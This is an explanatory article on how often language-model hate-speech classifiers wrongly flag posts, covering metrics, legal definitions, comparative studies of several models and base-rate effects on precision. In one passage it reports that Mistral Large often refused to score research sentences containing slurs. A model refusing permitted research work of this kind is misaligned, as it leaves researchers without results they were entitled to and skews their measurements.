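# Error rates of language-model hate-speech classifiers and the harm done by wrongful flags

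## What is a language-model hate-speech classifier, and what counts as an error?

A hate-speech classifier is a computer program that labels a post as hate speech or not. Hate speech attacks or dehumanises people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms have used classifiers for years because users publish far more than any staff could review. Increasingly, the classifier is a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns from very large bodies of text and can follow written instructions. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI to enforce its content rules. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor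 of AI* (2026).

All such classifiers flag some posts that are not hateful under the policy applied (false positives, or wrongful flags) and miss some that are (false negatives).

### The path of one post

Suppose a woman writes on a social network that a stranger on the bus called her sister an anti-Muslim slur. She spells out the slur and says that people who talk like that should be ashamed. Her post is counterspeech because it quotes hate to oppose it.

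Soon after she publishes, the classifier gives the post a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which should be higher the more likely the post is to break the rule. The system flags any post that scores above a threshold chosen by the platform. The choice of scoring model also affects what gets flagged. Discourse, which makes software for internet forums, documents a plug-in that scores posts for toxicity, and gives the example of someone telling a friend, with an expletive, that he loves him. At the default threshold, the standard model flags this, but a second model that reacts only to severe toxicity does not. The plug-in can also check a post before it is published and prompt the writer to confirm it.

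A flag leads to a penalty only if the platform acts on it. OpenAI suggests that developers who use its moderation model filter flagged content, send it to review, or intervene with the account that submitted it. Social networks usually remove the post, leave it up but show it to fewer people, or penalize the account, up to suspension.

What the woman learns about this depends on where she lives. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons, whether it acted under the law or under its own terms. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the ground for the decision, and any use of automated means. She then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide her complaint by automated means alone. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right, so the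 procedure covers missed hate speech as well as wrongful flags. After that, she can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and whose decision is not binding. Most small firms are exempt from the duties on complaints and outside settlement.

### Four kinds of system

Supervised classifiers are the oldest of the four. Engineers collect posts, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The best known is Google's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research, but its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Toxicity includes many kinds of rudeness, so a high score is weak evidence of hate speech. Training fixes what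 the score measures, so a forum owner can change the threshold but can't adjust the model to allow swearing.

A moderation endpoint is a ready-made classifier. Developers send it a post over the internet and get labels back. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that returns an overall flag, plus a separate flag and score for each category of harm. In OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for the service, "hate" covers content directed at people on grounds such as race, religion or disability, while "harassment" covers harassing language towards any target. A platform that looks only at the overall flag cannot tell hate from harassment. OpenAI defines the categories, and they may not match the platform's rule.

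To classify posts with a prompted general model, the operator writes the policy in ordinary language, submits it with each post, and asks for a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, without collecting new labels. In a support thread about the Perspective plug-in, Discourse recommends a feature of this type to forum owners because it can be adapted to each community. One owner in the thread had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 no longer adequate and was advised to try a newer version. Prompted models can also explain their verdicts. Many setups ask them only for a yes or no, without a score, so the wording of the prompt serves as the threshold. "Flag anything doubtful" sets a low threshold, and "flag only clear violations" sets a high one.

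Finally, a language model can replace the human reviewer who decided on flagged posts. The technology may be no different from a prompted model, but the system can now impose a penalty without anyone having seen the post. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system has consistently beaten existing methods in tests, and keeps people in charge of the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that deployment is beginning. The early results look good. In adult sexual solicitation, for example, the AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. But Meta's published results cover areas such as solicitation, scams and impersonation, and none is for hate speech, where the right decision often depends on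 who is speaking and why.

### Whose rule?

Offensive speech, such as calling a bus driver a useless idiot, is profane or insulting but does not attack a protected group. Calling everyone from his country vermin is hate speech under most definitions, though the definitions differ a good deal.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The prohibited attacks range from comparisons with animals to insults about intelligence. Criminal law in Europe is narrower. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires every EU member state to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national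 or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, sexual orientation and disability, though a state may add to it.

The post "Refugees are vermin" violates Meta's policy, which protects refugees from the most severe attacks, including comparisons with animals. It is probably not a crime under the EU minimum. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, interpret the Framework Decision as leaving out "refugees" and "foreigners" because neither word identifies a particular nationality or ethnic group. The post could still be a crime in Germany, because German law also protects "sections of the population". In the United States, the government could not punish it merely for being hateful, because the First Amendment has no exception for hate speech. The justices agreed on this in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), as explained in *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms*, a post on The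 Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

Zufall and colleagues also examined 425 German tweets that an earlier research dataset had labelled as abuse or insult, and found that 0.9% of them, about four tweets, were punishable under the EU standard. The annotators were laypeople using a decision tree, and they agreed only moderately with a lawyer on the final verdict, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even if it were several times higher, nearly all the abuse would be lawful. Most social media companies have more comprehensive standards than the law, as *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) notes. Platforms can also permit speech that the law prohibits. Meta, for instance, permits some allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and gives EU users a separate form for reporting posts that they believe break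 their country's hate-speech law.

Platform rules also change. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I don't like" as a prohibited expression when said about a protected group, but the current list doesn't include it. A classifier that still follows the old rule is probably making an error when it flags those words, even if the post is identical to one it was right to flag before.

### Counting the errors

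Researchers measure a classifier by comparing its output with reference labels, which are the judgements of human annotators. Annotators often disagree with one another, particularly about politics. If they judged 100 posts hateful and 100 harmless, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might flag 90 of the hateful posts and 30 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **100 hateful posts** | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
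| **100 harmless posts** | 30 false positives | 70 true negatives |

Suppose a classifier checks 100 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the hateful posts and 30 of the harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, which is 30 of 100, or 30%.

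The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with one minus precision, which is 25% in this example. The false-positive rate is the 30 wrongful flags divided by the number of harmless posts, while one minus precision is the same 30 divided by the number of flagged posts. The two figures are close here only because half the posts in the example are hateful. On a real platform, hateful posts are a small minority, so the figures can be very different.

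Many papers report a single number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low unless both precision and recall are high. A classifier therefore cannot get a good F1 by flagging almost nothing or, in a balanced collection like this one, by flagging everything. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which implies a judgment about how bad each type of error is, and it does not count the 70 harmless posts that the classifier correctly left unflagged.

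Now keep the same classifier and the same 200 posts, and move only the threshold:

| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% | 5% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | 75% | 90% | 30% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 60 | 62% | 97% | 60% | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall. Every post that scored above 0.8 also scores above 0.5, so the classifier still flags all the hateful posts it flagged before and may flag more, while the total number of hateful posts stays at 100. The effect on precision depends on the newly flagged posts. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 30 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones. Only 55% of these are hateful, compared with 92% of the posts already flagged, so precision falls. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 7 hateful posts and 30 harmless ones.

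Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision because, if the scores are reasonably accurate, lower-scoring posts are less often hateful. But if the very highest scores in a collection went to news reports full of quoted slurs, lowering the threshold past them would add posts that are actually hateful, and precision would rise.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spares 25 people a wrongful flag but leaves 30 more hateful posts visible to the people they attack. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens to flagged posts and how much harm the missed ones do, which the table doesn't show.

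### Three complaints that go by the name of error

The woman who quoted the slur might have any of three grievances, and each calls for a different remedy.

The classifier may have misapplied the rule. Meta's policy allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it if their intention is clear, and hers was. A flag on her post is therefore a false positive. Precision and the false-positive rate both measure this kind of error, and a better classifier would make it less often.

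The rule may instead be too broad. If she had quoted the stranger's words without comment, her intention might have been just as good but harder to see, and the same policy allows Meta to remove content whose intention is unclear. Removing her post on that ground would be a correct application of the rule, so it would not count towards any error rate measured against the policy, though she might well think it unjust. A more accurate classifier would only make such removals more reliably.

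Public debate often confuses these two complaints. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tracked comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Of some 1.28 million comments, 43,497 were deleted, and legal experts found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on country and platform. The think tank infers that platforms and page owners may be doing more harm by deleting lawful comments than by leaving unlawful ones up. Those percentages are not false-positive rates, because a lawful comment can be spam or break a platform's rule, and the study could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted it. The percentages also don't show how much illegal speech stayed up.

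The remaining grievance is that the system produced a false statement about her post. A language model that generates a rationale may wrongly describe her as directing the slur at someone, or attribute to her a sentence she never wrote. This can happen whether the verdict is right or wrong, so precision and recall do not measure it. If the platform copies the rationale into its statement of reasons, the woman receives an official account of something she did not do and has to answer it in her appeal.

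## How often do language models err on test collections, and do they agree with each other?

A test collection is a set of posts that already have reference labels. Error rates on these collections vary widely because they depend on the model, who wrote the posts and who labelled them. Models also disagree with each other about the same post, sometimes widely.

### Three models on 5,080 YouTube comments

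Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Muminovic chose only videos for which more than 20% of the comments in a trial sample were abusive. Muminovic and a second annotator independently labelled every comment, counting bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults and death-related threats as harmful. They agreed on 91% of the comments and settled the rest by discussion, which left 1,334 harmful comments and 3,746 harmless ones. Nearly all the comments were in English, with a few in Arabic and Indonesian.

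The same short prompt instructed each model to consider context, tone and potential impact, decide whether the comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", and answer 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The prompt did not include definitions, examples or the rest of the thread.

| Model | Harmful comments flagged (of 1,334) | Harmless comments flagged (of 3,746) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
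|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 143 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 354 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 83 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.022 | 0.808 |

Claude wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless comments but missed 28% of the harmful ones. Switching from Claude to GPT-4.1 would catch 161 more harmful comments and add 60 wrongful flags. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini would catch only 45 more and add 211 wrongful flags. How much these differences reflect ability is unclear, because a stricter or milder prompt might have changed each model's balance between the two errors.

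The models also made different mistakes. Of the 83 comments Claude wrongly flagged, the other two models both flagged only 12, so at least one of them got the remaining 71 right. Gemini often wrongly flagged expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself", while Claude more often wrongly flagged sarcasm and jokes. All three missed mockery. GPT-4.1, for example, did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile".

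That comment is cruel, but it does not attack anyone for a protected characteristic. The study measures cyberbullying, not just hate speech, and Muminovic does not report how many of the harmful comments were hate speech. Some flags that count as correct here would be wrongful under a hate-speech policy, so Claude's precision of 0.920 doesn't mean that 92% of its hate-speech flags would be right. The sample also contains far more abuse than an ordinary comment section, and it leaves out comments that YouTube had already removed, which may have been the most obvious cases.

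### Seven systems on the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tests whether different systems give the same score to the same text, using sentences generated from templates. Every hateful sentence opens with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and adds one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". The sentence may stop there or continue with one of 70 endings: 25 weak incitements, 25 strong ones and 20 specific calls to action.

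The fully factorial design, which combines every option in one slot with every option in the others, produced 958,500 hateful sentences. (That total implies 54 phrases rather than 55, since 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500, where 71 is the 70 endings plus the option of none.) The researchers also generated 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones, for a total of about 1.3 million.

Every group appears in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so only the group's name can explain why a system scores one group's sentences higher than another's. The groups include races, religions and sexual orientations, as well as Ivy League students, anti-vaxxers, Republicans and Nazis. The sentences use slurs for some of the groups.

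The seven systems were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Fasching and Lelkes prompted the general models to rate the text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and to decide whether it needed flagging. They report all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mean scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint. Mistral Large averaged 0.797, GPT-4o 0.569, and the other three systems between 0.583 and 0.714. Scores also varied widely for particular groups. For sentences about "woke people", means ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 on Mistral's, with Claude at 0.538. For "Christians", they ranged from 0.588 on Perspective to 0.970 on Mistral's endpoint, with OpenAI's endpoint at 0.814. The systems agreed most on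 sexual orientation, gender and race, and least on groups defined by education or by an interest, such as animal rights activists.

Prompt wording probably does not explain much of the differences between models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, running each one ten times. Each general model gave nearly the same answers throughout, and the differences between models remained.

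### Why these scores are not error rates

Counting errors requires a policy and a reference label for each sentence. The study has neither, and the researchers deliberately left a definition of hate speech out of the prompt. A low score for an insult to "woke people" may be correct if the policy protects religion but not political opinion, as OpenAI's "hate" category seems to. Mistral's 0.943 could reflect either good recall on hateful sentences or a tendency to score almost everything high.

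The scores are not directly comparable either. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that Mistral's endpoint flags text that scores above about 0.629, and OpenAI's above about 0.40. If a sentence scores 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's endpoint flags it. The general models had no single threshold. Claude flagged nearly every sentence with the most severe anti-Black slur regardless of the score, but its threshold was higher for other groups.

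Systems with the same average score can also behave very differently. A mean of 0.5 could come from scoring every sentence 0.5, or from scoring half of them 0 and the other half 1. OpenAI's endpoint was closer to the second pattern. The middle half of its scores spanned 0.747, compared with 0.014 for Mistral's.

The control sentences come closer to testing for wrongful flags, because a sentence such as "All blind people are great people" is harmless under any plausible policy. The paper gives figures for the positive sentences but does not report the neutral ones separately. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems had mean scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint averaged above 0.1 even for praise of blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans. Because these are mean scores, an average of 0.1 could result from very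 few flags or quite a lot.

Some of the highest scores in the positive set are harder to call mistakes. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives, and infer that Mistral's endpoint responds to the name of the group while OpenAI's responds to the tone of the sentence. But some definitions of hate speech include support for hateful organisations, and under those definitions OpenAI's low scores are the errors.

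The systems disagreed most about positive sentences that contained slurs. For sentences that praised Black people but named them with a slur, Claude's mean scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Which system is right depends on whether the policy bans the word itself, and often on who is speaking, and a template doesn't identify the speaker. Tests on real posts haven't settled the question. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle reclaimed slurs, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

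Template sentences also contain no irony, coded language, quotation or conversation, so they leave out much of what makes moderation difficult. Some are sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as a complaint that Ivy League students need to go back where they came from. The dataset's 958,500 sentences are built from a few dozen phrases, so they are much less varied than the same number of real posts. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its averages less reliable.

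The study shows that different systems can score the same text very differently. Finding out which system is right requires comparing the scores with human judgements. Fasching and Lelkes were working on that, according to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an article from their own university's Annenberg School for Communication.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all the general models in these two studies, and Perspective is about to close. Most newer tests cover only one or two of the leading models.

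Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and its cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna on four public English-language collections. They also tested "decision models", which are mostly small and choose from a fixed list of answers. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. Unlike the F1 for hateful posts alone, it also counts harmless posts that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

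| Collection | Source of the texts | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Test cases written to probe particular skills | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| Dynamic | Texts written to fool classifiers | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.801 |

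Both OpenAI models did much better on texts that people wrote for testing than on posts from social networks. Real posts may be harder to judge, or their labels may be less consistent, and these results can't show which. Since all four collections have been public for years, the models may also have seen some of the texts in training. On MHS, a small open model called Decider beat both OpenAI models by about 11 points or more, so a newer and larger model is not always better.

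On HateXplain, Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct. Sol found 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. The test set has 594 hateful posts and 1,330 others, so Luna must have wrongly flagged roughly 580 posts, a false-positive rate of about 44%. Sol wrongly flagged roughly 260, or about 20%. These rates are far higher than those of the older models on YouTube comments, but the difference is weak evidence about progress because the two tests define their categories differently. HateXplain separates hate speech from merely offensive speech, while the YouTube study counted a severe personal insult as harmful whatever its target.

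That boundary is where Sol had most trouble. When Paschalides and colleagues let it choose between hateful, offensive and normal, it called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. Some of these may be disputes about the label rather than mistakes. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so the researchers gave the models a definition from an older dataset with the same three classes. A model could apply that definition correctly and still disagree with the annotators. (Across the decision models, supplying a definition lowered agreement with the labels about as often as it raised it.)

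The scores of older supervised classifiers depend even more on the collection. Paschalides and colleagues trained three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, each on a different collection. Each version scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on new posts from its own collection, but the one trained on MHS scored 0.273 on HateCheck.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, tried to overcome this by fine-tuning a single model, a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples. The resulting model, HIPPO, averaged 70.3 out of 100 across 17 tasks, compared with 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and an average of 68.5 for the best published results on each task. Without the two tasks that involve producing text rather than classifying it, HIPPO averaged 71.0 and GPT-5-mini 58.6.

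But HIPPO had trained on other examples from each of the test datasets, while GPT-5-mini received only a short prompt. When Edman and colleagues retrained HIPPO with each test dataset left out in turn, its average on the 15 classification tasks fell to 58.0, slightly below GPT-5-mini's. HIPPO's lead therefore seems to come from learning how each dataset's annotators label posts, rather than from a better general grasp of hate speech. Training of this kind could still be very useful to a platform with plenty of posts labelled under its own policy. Even with that training, HIPPO scored lower than GPT-5-mini at picking out hateful posts in HatEval, which covers hate against immigrants and women (56.8 versus 66.8).

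In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on about 7,800 texts. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 748 texts, about 18% of the non-hateful ones, and missed 270 hateful texts, giving a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.918. F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians but 0.761 for texts about Black people. Language models wrote all of these texts, so the figures may not carry over to human posts. Becker and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini to label a new collection and scored other classifiers against those labels, so a classifier can be marked wrong for a correct answer where GPT-5-mini made a mistake.

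Error rates also vary by language. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a Claude model had higher precision and recall than Llama-based models in English and French, but in Greek it flagged too many texts and had lower precision than the Llama-based model.

### Agreement among newer models

Newer models may agree more than the ones Fasching and Lelkes tested. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, along with Bluesky's rules. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label (agreement of 0.78, corrected for chance). They agreed even more on the other posts. Even the shortest prompt described each label, so the models had a common standard that Fasching and Lelkes had withheld. That may explain some of the higher agreement,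 but the posts also differ, since they include pornography and graphic images, which may be easier to agree on than hate speech.

Many of the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen were about whether a post was rude or acceptable. Many of these cases have no obvious right answer. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, and they often disagreed with each other.

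The models' error rates differed despite their high agreement. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, while GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.58. These figures cover everything Bluesky labels as unsafe, not just hate speech. The sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so a single one changes recall by about four percentage points.

The test gave a clearer result on 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. With Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 flagged none of them. Llama Guard 4, a specialised Meta model for detecting unsafe content, flagged 15% under its own categories and 4% under Bluesky's policy. However, *Policy Over Purpose* found no consistent gap between specialised and general models on reclaimed slurs.

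### Current models without published figures

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published hate-speech error rates for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol is the most closely related model with results on hate speech alone. Research on Claude is further out of date, and *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (August 2026), which compared hate-speech detection across scripts, used Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which tested classifiers on representative samples of posts, used GPT-5.1 as its example of a state-of-the-art model.

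A platform that adopts one of the current models will therefore have to measure the model's errors itself. Paschalides and colleagues recommend that platforms do this in any case, on a sample of posts labelled under their own policies.

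## Why can a model that tests well be wrong about most of the posts it flags?

Hateful posts are rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled random samples of tweets from September 2022 in eight languages and found that about 3 in every 1,000 were hateful (*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*). In every 1,000 tweets, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts would flag about 20 harmless ones and at most 3 hateful ones. Most test collections hide this problem because researchers fill them with abusive posts to have enough to measure.

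### Deriving precision from prevalence

Suppose a platform publishes N posts and a share p of them is hateful. If the classifier's recall is R, it correctly flags pRN posts. If its false-positive rate is F, it also flags (1 − p)FN harmless ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one million posts have Twitter's average prevalence, p = 0.29%, and a classifier has the error rates of Claude 3 Opus in Muminovic's YouTube test, R = 0.72 and F = 0.022.

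- Of the 2,900 hateful posts, the classifier flags 2,088 and misses 812.
- Of the 997,100 harmless posts, it flags about 21,900.
- Precision is 2,088 ÷ 24,024, or 8.7%.

That is more than ten wrongful flags for every correct one. In Muminovic's own test the same two rates gave a precision of 92%, because 26.3% of the comments were harmful. Only the prevalence differs:

| Prevalence | Correct flags per million posts | Wrongful flags per million posts | Precision |
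|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3% (the YouTube test) | 189,360 | 16,214 | 92% |
| 10% | 72,000 | 19,800 | 78% |
| 1% | 7,200 | 21,780 | 25% |
| 0.60% (French tweets) | 4,320 | 21,868 | 16% |
| 0.29% (average of eight languages) | 2,088 | 21,936 | 8.7% |
| 0.11% (Portuguese tweets) | 792 | 21,976 | 3.5% |

Between 10% and 0.11%, the number of wrongful flags hardly changes, while the number of correct ones falls by 99%.

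Better recall would not help much. Even if the classifier caught all 2,900 hateful posts, precision would rise only to 11.7%. Lowering the false-positive rate, F, would help far more. To reach 90% precision with 2,088 correct flags, the classifier could make only 232 wrongful ones, so F would have to be about 0.023%, or one harmless post in 4,300. Claude's false-positive rate on the YouTube comments was about 95 times higher.

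Most test collections are also too small to show whether a classifier's rate of wrongful flags is that low. Muminovic's collection has 3,746 harmless comments, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.023% of harmless comments would be expected to flag about one of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.023%, a tester would have to run the classifier on about 13,000 harmless posts and find no wrongful flags.

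The 8.7% is an illustration rather than a forecast for any platform, because its rates come from a test of cyberbullying detection on videos chosen for their abuse. A random sample of posts would include many about football or lunch, which are easier to recognise as harmless, so the real false-positive rate could be much lower. It could also be higher under a hate-speech policy, which does not cover ordinary insults.

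Prevalence also changes what a score means. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective's scores assume a collection that is half toxic and half not. If a hate-speech score were built the same way and perfectly calibrated for such a collection, a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% probability that a post in it was hateful. On a platform where 0.29% of posts are hateful, the same score would mean a probability of about 2.6%, and a post would need to score above 0.997 to be more likely hateful than not.

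### One day of Twitter

To see how classifiers do on ordinary posts, Tonneau and colleagues started with every public tweet from a 24-hour period beginning on September 21, 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. From these they drew 540,000 original tweets: 45,000 in each of eight languages, and 45,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). They chose two-thirds of each sample at random and weighted the rest toward tweets that already had likes, replies or shares.

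Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. The majority label was used, although agreement was only moderate. The first author then checked every tweet that any of the three had labelled hateful. The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets out of 240,000.

For each language, the researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers. They measured performance by average precision, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the mean of the precision at each hateful post when the posts are sorted from highest score to lowest. If a collection has three hateful posts and they rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so the average precision is 0.6. A random ordering would have an average precision about equal to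 the prevalence.

Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages:

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Prevalence | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
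| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |

These scores are poor for a system that removes posts automatically. They are still about 50 times better than chance in French and nearly 60 times better in English, but only about 4 times better in Turkish, which Perspective does not officially support. Some of the figures are quite uncertain. The Portuguese score, for example, is based on 32 hateful tweets.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same day's tweets, compared this kind of sample with the usual tests. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on representative tweets. Some of that drop occurs because average precision falls as hate speech becomes rarer, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. The drop also reflects what the datasets contain. Classifiers did better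 in languages and countries where the groups attacked in academic datasets resembled those attacked on Twitter, while more labelled data made no clear difference.

The results also depend on how hate speech is defined. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which raised average prevalence to 0.7%. On Nigerian tweets, the best average precision was 0.31 under this definition but 0.05 under Twitter's narrower policy. The classifier that scored 0.31 was trained on labels that followed guidelines similar to *HateDay*'s, which may explain much of its advantage.

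### GPT-5.1 on the same tweets

The 2026 study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered yes or no to each tweet. It achieved high recall only with very low precision, as the formula predicts for a model that flags even a small share of harmless posts.

The test probably makes GPT-5.1 look somewhat worse than it is, because the prompt defined hate speech more broadly than the annotators' guidelines did. The prompt's definition included attacks based on age, disability, caste and serious disease, praise for hateful leaders, and "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. If the model flagged a tweet that mocked old people, it could be following the prompt, yet the flag would count as wrongful because the annotators' guidelines did not cover age. Tonneau and colleagues tried only this prompt, without examples, and showed the model each tweet without the conversation around it. A stricter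 prompt might have produced fewer wrongful flags but lowered recall.

The prompt can't explain all of the problem, because the supervised classifiers had it too. Lowering their thresholds to catch more hate quickly added many wrongful flags, and raising them left most of the hate unflagged. In *HateDay*, even the best classifier for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

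### Offensive posts outnumber hateful ones

The largest source of wrongful flags was offensive speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language were offensive but not hateful. In several languages, these offensive tweets outnumbered the hateful ones. Most of the other wrongful flags were on tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

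Offensive tweets share swear words and aggression with hateful ones, and they are much more common. In *HateDay* they were 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. This imbalance alone limits precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. If a platform has ten offensive posts for each hateful one, and its classifier wrongly flags 20% of the offensive posts, there will be two wrongful flags for every hateful post on the platform. Even if the classifier caught all the hate and never flagged a neutral post, only a third of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

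If GPT-6 Sol labeled 42% of offensive tweets hateful, as it did with the offensive posts in HateXplain, its precision could not exceed 49% with the French ratio or 11% with the Portuguese one. Sol's rate on random tweets may well differ, since HateXplain's offensive posts came from a collection built for hate-speech research. But a small change in the share of offensive tweets a model labels hateful would affect precision much more than a similar change in the share of hateful tweets it catches.

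### The hate that stayed online

Tonneau and colleagues also checked which tweets were still available in February 2023, five months after they were posted. About 80% of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples were. Another 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the account, and 11.8% had been deleted individually. The data does not show whether Twitter or the user deleted those individual tweets, so Twitter removed between about 9% and 20% of the hateful tweets.

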